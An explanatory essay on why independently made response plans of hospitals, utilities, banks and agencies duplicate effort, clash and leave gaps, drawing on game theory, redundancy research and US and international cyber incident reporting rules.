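# Why separately made response plans duplicate effort, clash and leave gaps

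## Response plans and what it means for them to fail together

A response plan is a decision an organisation makes in advance about what it will do if a stated event happens. Hospitals have response plans for power cuts, banks have them for cyber-attacks, and grid operators have them for storms. Each organisation writes its plan around its own duties and budget. A plan can suit those well and still work badly when other organisations carry out their plans at the same time.

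In a hypothetical town, the hospital's plan for a power cut relies on a diesel generator cooled by mains water, because that type is cheap and dependable. The water company plans to lower the mains pressure two hours into a power cut, so that the backup fuel for its pumps lasts until morning. An inspector who read either plan alone would approve it. One winter the power goes out for nine hours, the water pressure drops in the third hour, and the hospital's generator overheats and stops.

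A response plan's trigger is the observation or threshold that activates it. The water company's trigger is two hours without grid power. A plan's protocol is the part that others must deal with, such as message formats, terms, timings, equipment settings and conditions for reconnecting. The water company's lower pressure setting is part of its protocol, even if nobody there realized a hospital would have to deal with it.

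Plans can fail together in four ways. They can duplicate each other, which means that several plans cover the same danger and the extra cover isn't worth the resources it takes. (Extra cover that is worth the resources, because one plan may work when another fails, is called redundancy.) They can leave a gap, which is a danger worth preparing for that no plan covers. Their protocols can be incompatible, as they were in the town. Finally, the plans may not be jointly feasible, because several owners count on the same limited help and there aren't enough resources to carry out all the plans at once. AI developers also have plans of this sort, and Mengesha (2026) claims in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* that their safety policies lack coordination.

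The generator may have stopped for either of two reasons. The hospital's engineers may not have known that the water pressure would drop. Or everyone may have known, and the water company lowered it anyway because it had to pay for the fuel and was not responsible for the patients. A phone call would have prevented the failure in the first case but would do little in the second.

### Three benchmarks

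Some made-up costs help distinguish the two stories. Suppose the hospital can buy the water-cooled generator or a more expensive air-cooled one, and the water company can lower the pressure or keep it the same. Each cell lists the hospital's expected cost, then the company's, then the total, in millions of pounds over the life of the plans.

| | Company lowers pressure | Company holds pressure |
|---|---|---|
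| Hospital buys water-cooled | 12 + 1 = 13 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Hospital buys air-cooled | 7 + 1 = 8 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

The 12 includes the expected harm from a failed generator. The 7 is made up of 4 for the air-cooled machine and 3 for trucking in the water the wards still need.

Plans are isolated when each is best for its owner only if the owner ignores how the other planners will respond. The hospital assumes normal water pressure and buys the water-cooled generator, expecting to pay 2 instead of 4. The company lowers the pressure, expecting to pay 1 instead of 2. With both plans in place, they pay 13 in total.

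Plans are equilibrium plans when each is best for its owner given what the others will in fact do, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies in which every player's strategy is a best response, meaning that it maximises that player's expected payoff given the strategies of all the others. The paper also notes that a single move in a game can represent a complete contingency plan, one that settles every decision that might come up, so the concept applies to response plans. In the town, a hospital that knows the pressure will drop compares 12 with 7 and buys the air-cooled generator. The company still lowers the pressure, since that is cheaper for it whatever the hospital does, and the total is 8.

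The joint optimum is the set of plans with the best total result for everyone affected. Here the company holds the pressure, the hospital buys the cheap generator, and the total is 4.

So the difference between 13 and 8 comes from the two sides not knowing each other's plans, and it disappears when they learn them. The difference between 8 and 4 remains even when both sides know everything, because it comes from an externality, a cost or benefit of a plan that falls on someone other than its owner. Once the hospital has its air-cooled generator, lowering the pressure saves the company 1 and costs the hospital 3, but the company's accounts don't include the hospital's cost.

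*When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals (2025)* generalizes this for the class of games it treats. An equilibrium among selfish players is also best for the team if and only if each player's marginal incentive (what they stand to gain or lose from a small change in what they do) lines up with the team's around the equilibrium. The town's choices come in whole steps, but the misalignment is still clear, because holding the pressure would lower the total from 8 to 6 while raising the company's own cost from 1 to 2.

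Externalities tend to bite harder as the number of planners grows. Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, uses a simple model of a firm in which *n* people create a total value *v*, each receives an equal share *v/n*, and person *i* alone pays the cost *cᵢ* of his or her own action. Person *i*'s payoff is therefore

*v/n − cᵢ*

and Ui shows that the equilibria are exactly those of a team in which everybody tries to maximise *v/n* minus the sum of all the costs. The total for the group, though, is *v* minus the sum of all the costs. In effect the group behaves like a team that values its common product at one *n*th of what it is worth. Put ten organisations in place of the people, and let one of them consider a drill that would cost it 3 and bring benefits of 10, spread evenly over all ten. It would get back 1, so it skips the drill, and the ten of them together lose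 7. Nobody in this story is ignorant of anything.

The joint optimum is best by definition, but equilibrium plans can do worse than isolated ones, because planners who know about each other can make choices that leave them all worse off. For example, two factories might share one repair crew. A factory that thinks it is alone will call the crew only when a fault is certain, since calling at the first alarm means paying for false alarms. If both factories plan this way, each has an expected cost of 3, which allows for the chance that the crew is busy. If they know about each other, each must also consider when the other will call. A factory that calls early while the other waits has an expected cost of 2 and leaves the other with 6. If both call early, each has an expected cost of 5. Calling early is cheaper whatever the other does (2 against 3, or 5 against 6), so both call early, and the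 total rises from 6 under the isolated plans, which were the joint optimum, to 10.

This is consistent with theory. Ui notes that more information is always better when people have a common goal but can be worse when their goals differ, as game theorists have shown since at least 1977. The information in Ui's model is about the state of the world, not the existence of rivals, so the model supports the factory example only by analogy. Still, it is a reason for some caution about assuming that organisations will coordinate if they simply share their plans with each other.

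### When the planners agree on everything

Externalities can hold equilibrium plans below the joint optimum, and so can settling on the worse of two equilibria. The second problem can arise even among planners who share a single goal. Team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s on, gives the clearest account of it. A team is a group whose members want the same thing but control different actions and have different information. *Team Decision Problems*, a discussion paper by Radner and Marschak (1955), set out an early version of the theory, and the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* published a paper under the same title in 1962.

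Radner (1962) called an equilibrium of a team "person-by-person maximal"; later writers mostly say "person-by-person optimal". *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (Sanjari and Yüksel, 2018) gives the formal definitions. A set of policies is person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the team's result by changing only their own policy. It is team-optimal, meaning the joint optimum for a group with one goal, if no other set of policies would do better, however many members change at once.

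Suppose a fire service and an ambulance service must each choose a radio system for major incidents. They share one goal, so each cell in a table of their possible choices needs only one number, the result for both.

| | Ambulance: old system | Ambulance: new system |
|---|---|---|
| Fire: old system | 1 | 0 |
| Fire: new system | 0 | 2 |

The joint optimum is for both the fire and ambulance services to use the new system. Suppose, however, that both are on the old one. If either service switches alone, their crews cannot talk to each other and the result falls from 1 to 0. Switching together would double the result, but neither service can improve it alone, so staying on the old system is an equilibrium. This holds even though the services agree on everything, know each other's plans perfectly and care about the whole result.

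Each of them lacks enough confidence that the other will switch. If the fire chief puts the chance of the ambulance service switching at *p*, the new system has an expected result of 2*p* and the old one 1 − *p*, so the fire service should switch only if *p* is above one third. That is a low threshold, and a single meeting might be enough to reach it. But someone has to call the meeting, and planners who check only whether their own plans could be better will never find a reason to.

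Marschak and Radner later pointed out that a team's joint optimum is always an equilibrium, which Emmons and colleagues call an "obvious point." The radios show that an equilibrium is not always a joint optimum. According to *What Is Team Theory*, the main problem of the field is working out when an equilibrium is also a joint optimum.

Radner showed that if the team's payoff is smooth and concave in all the members' decisions taken together, then, under some technical conditions, a person-by-person optimum is also the joint optimum. Such a payoff is like a landscape with a single rounded hill: if no step along any one member's axis leads upwards, you are at the top. The payoff can have this shape when members decide amounts, such as how many crews each station keeps on call. The radio table has two summits, and no planner can move the team from one to the other alone, because switching alone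 creates a mismatch. I therefore expect this kind of trouble mostly where planners choose between standards, and less where they choose quantities, though payoffs over quantities can have second summits too.

Radner's result, as Sanjari and Yüksel present it, applies to static teams, in which no member's action affects what another member observes. Incidents often don't meet this condition, because one organisation's action can be what another observes. In the town, the hospital's first sign of trouble might well be the falling pressure. Sanjari and Yüksel also consider teams with infinitely many members and an average cost, where person-by-person optimality is a very weak standard. No single member's change moves the average, so meeting the standard is almost no evidence that the team as a whole is doing well.

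Planners who share a goal can also get stuck when they need to do different things. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, two identical self-driving taxis serve two groups of people, one going home and one going to work. If the taxis split up, the payoff is 2. If both drive to the same group, it is 1, because the other group's trip isn't made. If each taxi chooses by tossing a fair coin, the expected payoff is 1.5. Neither taxi can raise it alone, because every choice gives 1.5 when the other taxi is tossing a coin. Agreeing on which taxi serves which group would give 2. Two agencies working from the same template could end up in a similar position, where neither can improve the result by changing only its own plan.

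### Resilience of firms and resilience of the system

Regulators have run into the same problem in practice. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) sets out its Financial Policy Committee's approach to operational resilience, which is the ability to prevent, respond to, recover from and learn from disruptions such as cyber-attacks and failed IT systems. The committee, which oversees the stability of the UK financial system, considers a firm resilient if it can keep its own important services going, and the system resilient if households and businesses can still make payments, borrow and insure themselves. It calls firms' resilience the "essential foundation" for the system's resilience, but adds that it may not be enough, because some risks exist only at the level of the system and adding up the risks of individual firms will miss them.

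This section is about one of those risks. The committee warns that, during a disruption, actions taken in the interests of one firm could cause unanticipated disruption elsewhere. That warning covers both causes from the town example, since "unanticipated" describes the hospital, which did not know about the pressure, and "in the interests of one firm" describes the water company, which had no reason to care. *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* (Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues, 2024), a Bank staff paper supplementing the committee's document, traces the system's vulnerabilities to "underlying externalities". It uses the term more loosely than economists tend to, and includes the structure of the financial system under it.

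Their main example is disconnection. A firm that suspects a cyber-attack on a company it is connected to may cut the link to protect its own systems and data. This is sensible for the firm but can leave its customers and other firms stranded. In November 2023 ransomware hit ICBC Financial Services, a US broker-dealer, which then disconnected from the bank BNY Mellon. The attack did not spread to other firms, but ICBC Financial Services lost access to the electronic platform for settling trades in US government bonds, its clients had to reroute their trades, and a backlog of settlements built up.

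This is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but rather weak evidence that its effects are large. The effects here were limited, partly because traders had other ways into the same market, and in March 2024 the committee wrote that no operational incident in the financial sector had yet done material damage to financial stability. Disconnecting was also quite possibly the right decision for everyone, even counting the backlog. Adeney and colleagues do not compare the outcome with what would have happened had the link stayed open, and without that comparison nobody can tell how far the firm's plan was from the joint optimum.

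Even a target that regulators set with the whole system in mind can be wrong for it in a particular incident. The committee expects the financial system to be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due. In 2022 the Bank tested firms against an imagined incident that corrupted payment data. The committee kept the target afterwards, but accepted that in some incidents rushing to meet the deadline could harm stability more than missing it.

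The committee's response has two parts. Firms must consider how their own actions in an incident might affect the wider financial system. This partly addresses both causes, because it makes firms look at other firms and gives them a regulatory reason to care about what they see. The committee itself looks for gaps across the system that the rules for individual firms do not cover.

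## Duplicated effort, and when it is useful

A system can have many plans and still leave gaps because too many of them cover the same danger. Game theorists study this with the covering game. Each agency can prepare for one danger, and each danger has a value, which is the harm that preparation would avert. *The Importance of System-Level Information in Multiagent Systems Design* (2017) defines the group's result as the total value of the covered dangers, counting each danger once however many agencies prepare for it.

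Agencies choose by what they themselves get, though, which might be funding, public approval or a legal duty off their desk. In the notation of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018), when *k* agencies prepare for a danger of value *v*, each of them receives

*v × f(k)*

where *f* is the rule for sharing credit. The simplest rule is an equal split, *f(k)* = 1/*k*, so that two agencies on a danger worth 10 get 5 each.

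In a simple example, two agencies each choose one of two dangers, worth 10 and 6, and split the value equally if they choose the same one. If they plan in isolation, both choose the larger danger, and together they cover 10 of a possible 16. If they know each other's choice, one of them moves to the smaller danger, because moving brings it 6 and staying brings 5, and together they cover all 16. If the smaller danger is worth only 4, both agencies choose the larger one whether or not they know each other's choice, because moving would bring only 4.

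| Dangers worth | Isolated plans cover | Equilibrium plans cover | Joint optimum covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6 | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 and 4 | 10 | 10 | 14 |

When the two dangers are worth 10 and 6, the whole loss comes from ignorance, but when they are worth 10 and 4, it comes from incentives. In the second case, an agency that moved to the smaller danger would add 4 to the group's result but lose 1 itself, because the 5 in credit it gave up would go to the agency it left behind. A grant of slightly more than 1 would be enough to make it move.

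An agency benefits most from knowing what the other has chosen. If each knows only that the other exists and faces the same decision, they might both stay, or both move and cover just 6. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each picks the danger worth 10 with a probability of 7/8, because at that point both options bring the same expected credit, 5.625. On average they then cover 11.25 of the 16, which recovers only about a fifth of the loss.

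### How bad an equilibrium can be

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved that in a broad class of games, which includes this one, every equilibrium achieves at least half the value of the joint optimum. In the covering game, if an equilibrium misses a danger that the joint optimum covers, the agency that covers it in the optimum could switch to it and collect its whole value, since no other agency is there. The agency doesn't switch, so it must already be getting at least that much credit. Each agency covers only one danger, so each missed danger belongs to a different agency, and the missed dangers together can't be worth more than the total credit the agencies receive. That total equals the value of the dangers they cover in the equilibrium. The missed value is therefore no larger than the covered value, and the joint optimum is worth at most twice the equilibrium.

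The general theorem has three conditions. First, adding a plan must never lower the group's result, and must add less the more plans there already are. Second, each agency's payoff must be at least what the group would lose if that agency dropped out. Third, the payoffs must not sum to more than the group's result. An equal split of credit meets all three conditions.

Many real arrangements don't meet these conditions. The drill that none of the ten organisations would pay for breaks the condition on payoffs, and its equilibrium achieves none of the available gain. Vetta's floor of half the available gain also applies only to equilibrium plans. If ten isolated agencies face ten dangers of nearly equal value and all pick the top one on the list, they cover about a tenth of what they could.

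Even where the conditions hold, an equilibrium can be barely better than the guaranteed minimum. For example, ten agencies might face one danger worth 10 and nine dangers each worth slightly less than 1. If all ten prepare for the largest danger, each gets a credit of 1, and none gains by switching to a smaller one. Together they cover 10 out of nearly 19, or about 53%. In larger versions of this example, with more agencies and more small dangers, the share approaches half.

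A rule that gives no credit for duplicated work fixes this for the dangers worth 10 and 4, since two agencies that both get nothing for the larger danger will soon split up, but in other cases it can leave a danger uncovered. Suppose a fire service can prepare for floods (worth 10) or chemical leaks (worth 9), while the coastguard can prepare only for floods. If the fire service has already taken floods, the coastguard would get no credit for joining, so it stays idle. The fire service has no reason to give up 10 for 9, and nobody prepares for chemical leaks. If the agencies split the credit equally instead, the coastguard joins because it gets 5. That cuts the fire service's credit to 5, so it switches to chemical leaks, and the temporary duplication leads the agencies to cover both dangers, worth 19 in total.

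No rule of this kind removes the problem entirely. According to *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021), the computer scientist Martin Gairing proved that the best guarantee any such rule can give in covering games is 1 − 1/*e*, about 63% of the optimum. The paper's own rule guarantees at least 1 − *c*/*e* in a wider class of games, where *c* ranges from 0, if the last plan to cover a danger adds as much as the first, to 1, if it adds nothing. The guarantee is therefore higher when extra cover keeps some of its value. At *c* = 0.5, it is 82%.

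These guarantees describe the outcome once agencies have finished adjusting to each other. *Best Response Sequences and Tradeoffs in Submodular Resource Allocation Games* (2024) shows a trade-off between a rule's worst case in the long run and its worst case after every agency has revised its choice once. Organisations that rewrite their response plans every few years might reasonably care more about the result after one round of revisions.

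### Every duplicate leaves a gap somewhere

When capacity is fixed, each duplicated effort leaves a gap elsewhere. If ten agencies can each cover one of ten dangers but together cover only seven, three agencies are duplicating others' work and three dangers are uncovered.

Suppose the dangers are equally serious and each agency picks one at random. A given agency misses a given danger with a probability of 9/10, and all ten agencies miss it with a probability of

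(9/10)¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so on average about 3.5 of the ten dangers go uncovered. The chance that the agencies happen to cover all ten is about 1 in 2,800. Hiring more agencies is an expensive cure. With twenty of them the average number of gaps is still 1.2, and it takes 44 to bring it below 0.1, whereas ten agencies with a shared list could cover everything.

The calculation assumes that agencies choose at random, so it may well understate how much real plans overlap. Agencies that read the same risk assessments and remember the same recent disaster will make more similar choices than chance would produce. But agencies often have legal remits that keep their work separate, and the calculation doesn't include those.

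### When overlap protects

A second plan has value if the first might fail, which the discussion so far has left out. Martin Landau, a political scientist, opened a well-known 1969 defence of overlap with an emergency landing he had been through. The rudder had malfunctioned, and the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. An airliner is reliable because it has many parts that look unnecessary until another part breaks, and Landau thought government could be reliable in the same way.

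Landau also argued that duplication helps people detect errors, besides providing backup. In a passage that Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reproduces, he wrote that in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", "error could not be detected". For example, if two agencies estimate how many people a flood would displace and their answers differ, someone knows to check, whereas a wrong estimate from a single agency looks just like a right one. Jonathan Bendor turned the case for redundancy in government into formal models in 1985.

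When plans fail independently, having more than one can greatly reduce the chance that every plan fails. If each plan fails 10% of the time, two plans will both fail 1% of the time, and three will all fail 0.1% of the time.

The benefit of a second plan depends mostly on whether the plans fail independently. Suppose each plan fails 10% of the time, and 30% of those failures have a cause that disables every plan at once, such as a shared phone network or a flood map copied from the same consultant. The common cause then strikes 3% of the time, and the remaining failures, 7% for each plan, coincide by chance about 0.5% of the time. Both plans therefore fail together about 3.5% of the time, which is much better than 10% but more than three times the 1% expected of independent plans. A third plan barely helps, because the total can't fall below 3% unless the common cause is removed. Norman's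 *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) describes a DC-10 airliner whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed.

### When overlap backfires

An extra plan adds less protection if the same cause can make all the plans fail. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, a 2004 article about the rush to add guards at American nuclear sites after September 2001, Scott Sagan went further and argued that extra protection can make a site less safe. He described three ways this can happen: an added part can bring down the whole system, people can make less effort because others are also on duty, and people can take bigger risks because they feel protected.

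Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains the first with aircraft engines. More engines make it less likely that all of them stop, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the plane. As an invented example, if each engine had a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.1% chance of a fatal fire, and the plane could fly on any one engine, the risk of a crash would be about 1.1% with one engine, 0.21% with two, and back up to 0.30% with three. For guards, the equivalent of the fire is an insider who helps the attackers.

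Ghaffarzadegan also built a simulation of a guard force from Sagan's three ideas. In it, the insider threat made security fall as the force grew. Slackening by guards wasted effort and made the insider problem worse, while overconfidence alone didn't cause a backfire. Because the simulation assumes Sagan's ideas, the results show that the ideas are consistent with each other, but they provide little evidence of how often these effects occur.

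Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined that point. In Sagan's illustration of slackening, a lone guard is 75% effective and each new guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn kept the starting point but had each new guard reduce every guard's effectiveness by 15%, or by 5%, of its previous level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job, assuming the guards succeed or fail independently.

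| Guards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan: subtract 15 points | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Bunn: multiply by 0.95 | 75% | 92% | 97% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The collapse therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, and Bunn knew of no public data on the real shape. He also noted that adding guards can help. Guards who feel outnumbered may run, and a larger force can post people in pairs so that no insider is ever alone with anything critical. He finds it more plausible that effectiveness declines gradually, given how many sites around the world employ large guard forces. That seems right, though large forces would also be common if every site were making the same mistake.

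*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political leader who chooses how many agencies to give a task to, when the agencies have their own views about policy and choose their own effort. In the model, redundancy helps the leader when the agencies' aims differ from the leader's. It helps less if even one agency roughly shares the leader's aims, and several agencies can then do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others.

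A small example, much simpler than Ting's model, shows how. An agency that prepares carefully fails 10% of the time, and one that prepares carelessly fails 40% of the time. Each agency counts the work of careful preparation as a loss of 2 and a failure of the whole response as a loss of 10. A lone agency expects to lose 3 if it is careful (2 for the work and 1 from possible failure) and 4 if it is careless, so it is careful. Now add a second agency that fails independently of the first. The response then fails only if both agencies fail. If the other agency is careful, each expects to lose 2.1 by being careful and 0.4 by being careless. If the other is careless, the figures are 2.4 and 1.6. Both agencies are therefore careless, and the response fails 16% of the time, compared with 10% for one agency alone. If each had believed it was alone, both would have been careful and the response would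 have failed 1% of the time. In the extreme case, each agency leaves the danger entirely to the other and neither prepares for it, which leaves a gap.

### Telling duplication from redundancy

These considerations fit into one test. An extra plan is redundancy if

*v × (q − q′) > c*

and duplication if the left side is smaller. Here *v* is the harm that the danger would do, *q* is the chance that all the existing plans fail, and *q′* is the chance that they all still fail once the extra plan is in place. The cost *c* includes whatever the plan costs other people, and whatever good the same resources would have done elsewhere.

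In the earlier example, two agencies cover a danger worth 10 while a danger worth 4 goes uncovered. Suppose their plans fail independently. If each plan fails 10% of the time, the second agency adds 10 × (0.10 − 0.01) = 0.9 by staying and would add 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 by moving to the uncovered danger, so staying duplicates effort. If each plan fails half the time, the second agency adds 10 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 2.5 by staying and would add only 4 × 0.5 = 2 by moving. Staying is then the joint optimum, even though the arrangement looked like a failure of incentives. Moving becomes better again if each plan still fails half the time but a common cause makes both fail together more than 30% of the time.

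People who apply the test by intuition are most likely to misjudge *q′*. Multiplying failure rates gives the right answer only if the plans have no common cause of failure and nobody changes their behaviour on hearing about the other plan. In the example of the careless agencies, *q* is 0.10 and *q′* is 0.16, so the extra agency is a bad idea even if it costs nothing. Estimates of *q′* need evidence from plans running side by side. Bunn suggested using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already had to undergo, and joint exercises could provide similar evidence for response plans.

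### Reporting one cyber-attack to many authorities

Cyber incident reporting is a good place to try the test. A firm that suffers a serious attack often has to report it to several authorities, each with its own form, threshold and deadline. In September 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security published a count of 45 federal reporting requirements in force across 22 agencies, with 7 more on the way, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (2023). TechTarget reported that differences in definitions, reporting channels, timelines and content caused the most trouble. The department recommended a model definition of a reportable incident and a common form.

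Most of the rules apply only to particular industries, so no firm files 45 reports. But a publicly traded American defence contractor must already notify the defence department of an incident within 72 hours, and the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out that both duties will remain when a new general rule, described below, takes effect.

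Some of this overlap is useful. A financial regulator and a cyber-security agency want different facts and can do different things with them, and if one loses or misreads a report, the other may not. But extra reports give almost no protection against the firm's own mistakes, because they all come from the same few people working from the same investigation. If the firm hasn't noticed the attack or has misunderstood it, none of the authorities will have correct information.

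The extra work falls mostly on the firm, where the people who can fill in the forms are often the ones who should be stopping the attack. For the authority that writes the form, this burden is an externality. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, found a similar pattern in Chinese public-private partnerships, where more overlap between authorities was associated with higher compliance costs for contractors. This correlation doesn't show whether the benefits of the overlap outweighed its costs.

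Both causes from the covering game seem to apply here. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, blames the fragmentation on reporting approaches that "developed independently over time", which sounds like isolated planning. Its remedy is a common format, which *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) sets out in 87 items of information, 39 of them optional. A bank could fill in one record and reuse it for many authorities. In the terms of the test, this lowers *c* for each extra report but does not change the number of reports.

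FIRE standardises part of the protocol but not triggers or deadlines, so two authorities could both adopt it and still disagree about whether an incident needs reporting, or by when. Authorities can choose whether to adopt it and how much of it to use. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to hear how adoption has gone. It also notes that a bank could use the format to translate between existing requirements even if no authority adopts it, which is a modest benefit.

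The American remedy is slower but more forceful. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require firms in 16 sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. When CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, it estimated that about 316,000 organisations would be covered. It missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), and then missed its own targets of May and September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the agency sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears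 Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

Three years after the government counted its own overlapping rules, none of the new reporting duties under CIRCIA was in force. Ignorance of the overlap can't explain the delay. Some of the delay came from arguments about how many firms the rule should cover, but each authority also has good reasons to keep its own form, which suits its needs and which other people fill in.

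CIRCIA could easily add to the duplication at first. Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) notes that the organisations CIRCIA covers include 72,000 defence contractors and subcontractors that already report to the defence department. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told Federal News Network that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the rule fit existing requirements (*White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). The rule does this mainly through an exception for firms that report to another federal agency, provided that agency has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. The firm then writes one report that both agencies read, which keeps most of the benefit of overlap for much less work. How much duplication this removes depends on how many agencies sign such agreements.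 The exception also creates a new risk that CISA will receive no report if the other agency fails to pass it on.

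## Gaps that no plan covers

A danger can go uncovered even though every organisation wants it covered and any one of them could cover it alone. *Let George Do It* points out that nobody reports a hazard if everyone who sees it believes somebody else will. Diekmann (1985) modelled this problem as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

Each of *n* players can pay a cost *c* to secure a benefit *b* for all of them, where *b* is larger than *c*. One volunteer is enough, and any others pay *c* for nothing. Suppose five towns lie below a dam and a single siren could warn them all. The siren is worth 10 to each town and costs 2 to build. A town should build one if it expects no other town to, because it then gets 8 instead of nothing. If it expects another town to build, it should wait, because it then gets 10 instead of 8.

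The best outcome for the towns as a group is for exactly one of them to build, and this is also an equilibrium. But there are five such equilibria, one for each town, and every town prefers the four in which another town pays. Unless the towns agree on one equilibrium, no town knows whether it is the one that should build.

Towns that are alike and have no agreement might all behave alike, each waiting with some probability *q*. Building gives a town *b − c* for certain. Waiting gives it *b*, unless the other *n* − 1 towns all wait too. A town will leave its choice to chance only if both options are equally good, so

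*b − c* = *b* × (1 − *q*^(*n* − 1))

which gives

*q* = (*c/b*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

The chance that all *n* towns wait, and nobody builds the siren, is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times, or

(*c/b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

With *c/b* = 0.2, the chance that no town builds the siren is 4% for two towns, about 13% for five and about 17% for ten. The more towns that could build the siren, the less likely it is that any of them will. This is because a town is undecided between building and waiting only if there is a 20% chance that all the others wait, however many others there are. The chance of no siren is that 20% multiplied by the town's own chance of waiting, which rises from 20% with two towns to 67% with five.

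Isolated planners would do something quite different. If each town assumes that nobody else will act, all five build.

| Five towns | Isolated plans | Equilibrium where all behave alike | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirens built, on average | 5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Chance of no siren | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Average result per town | 8 | 8 | 9.6 |

The towns are exactly as well off in the equilibrium as under the isolated plans, because what they save on sirens they lose in unannounced floods. So when they learn about each other without agreeing who will act, they replace duplicate sirens with a risk of having none. People outside the game are worse off as a result. If visitors to a campsite by the river would lose 50 without a siren, they lose nothing under the isolated plans and 6.7 on average in the equilibrium. Assigning the siren to one town would be better than either, and the assignment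 would need little enforcement, since a town that knew the others were relying on it would lose 8 by doing nothing.

### Volunteers in the laboratory

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, ran the game with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 people over 20 rounds. Everyone in a group earned 1 if at least one person volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and each volunteer paid 0.2. That cost was a quarter of the 0.8 each person gained from having a volunteer.

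Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the chance that nobody volunteered fell as groups grew, whereas the theory predicts that it rises. Goeree and colleagues could explain this by adding noise to the equilibrium, so that people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, especially when the two are nearly equally good. *Application*, a chapter of an online textbook, refitted their model and got almost the same estimates. The table compares the exact equilibrium with the chapter's fitted volunteering rates, and the chances that nobody volunteers follow from those rates.

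| Group size | Each volunteers (exact) | Nobody volunteers (exact) | Each volunteers (noisy) | Nobody volunteers (noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 19% | 31% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 21% | 24% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 22% | 20% | 7% |

In a group of twelve, a modest amount of volunteering beyond what self-interest recommends removes two thirds of the predicted gaps.

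Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had people play only once, so they could not learn from earlier rounds, and used groups of up to about 100. One volunteer was enough to secure a benefit of 10 euros, and volunteering cost 5 or 8 euros. Among groups of three, 67% had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41% at the higher one. All 16 of the larger groups had at least one volunteer, and most had far more than they needed. In a group of 103, about 22 people each paid 5 euros to volunteer. The evidence for very large groups is thin, since only one group of around 100 played at each cost, but it agrees with the wider literature. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments support the prediction that each player volunteers less in a larger group, but typically not the prediction that larger groups fail more often.

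The small groups are probably the better guide to response plans, because usually only a handful of organisations can cover a given danger. It is also unclear whether organisations err on the side of generosity, as individuals do when their mistakes help large groups. A plan that a budget committee must approve may come closer to the exact equilibrium than a decision one person makes in a few seconds.

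Waiting to see whether somebody else steps forward does not reliably solve the problem either. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups found one, but about two thirds of those did so only in the last moments. In a real incident, the damage might have happened by then.

### Best effort, summed effort and weakest effort

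One siren protects everybody, but against many dangers a single effort is not enough. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that a group's protection can depend on the sum of its members' efforts, on the largest single effort or on the smallest.

A flaw in widely used software is a best-effort danger, since one working patch protects every user. A river flood held back with sandbags is closer to a summed-effort danger, because each lorry-load helps a little, no matter who sends it. If ten landowners each build one section of a flood wall, their protection depends on the weakest effort, because the water comes in over the lowest section.

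Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding when the weakest effort determines the outcome and the most when the best effort does. Their experiments, in which players moved in sequence, strongly confirmed this. A landowner who spends too little on their section of a flood wall gets flooded, and nobody else's section can make up for it, whereas a firm that doesn't write a software patch can use someone else's.

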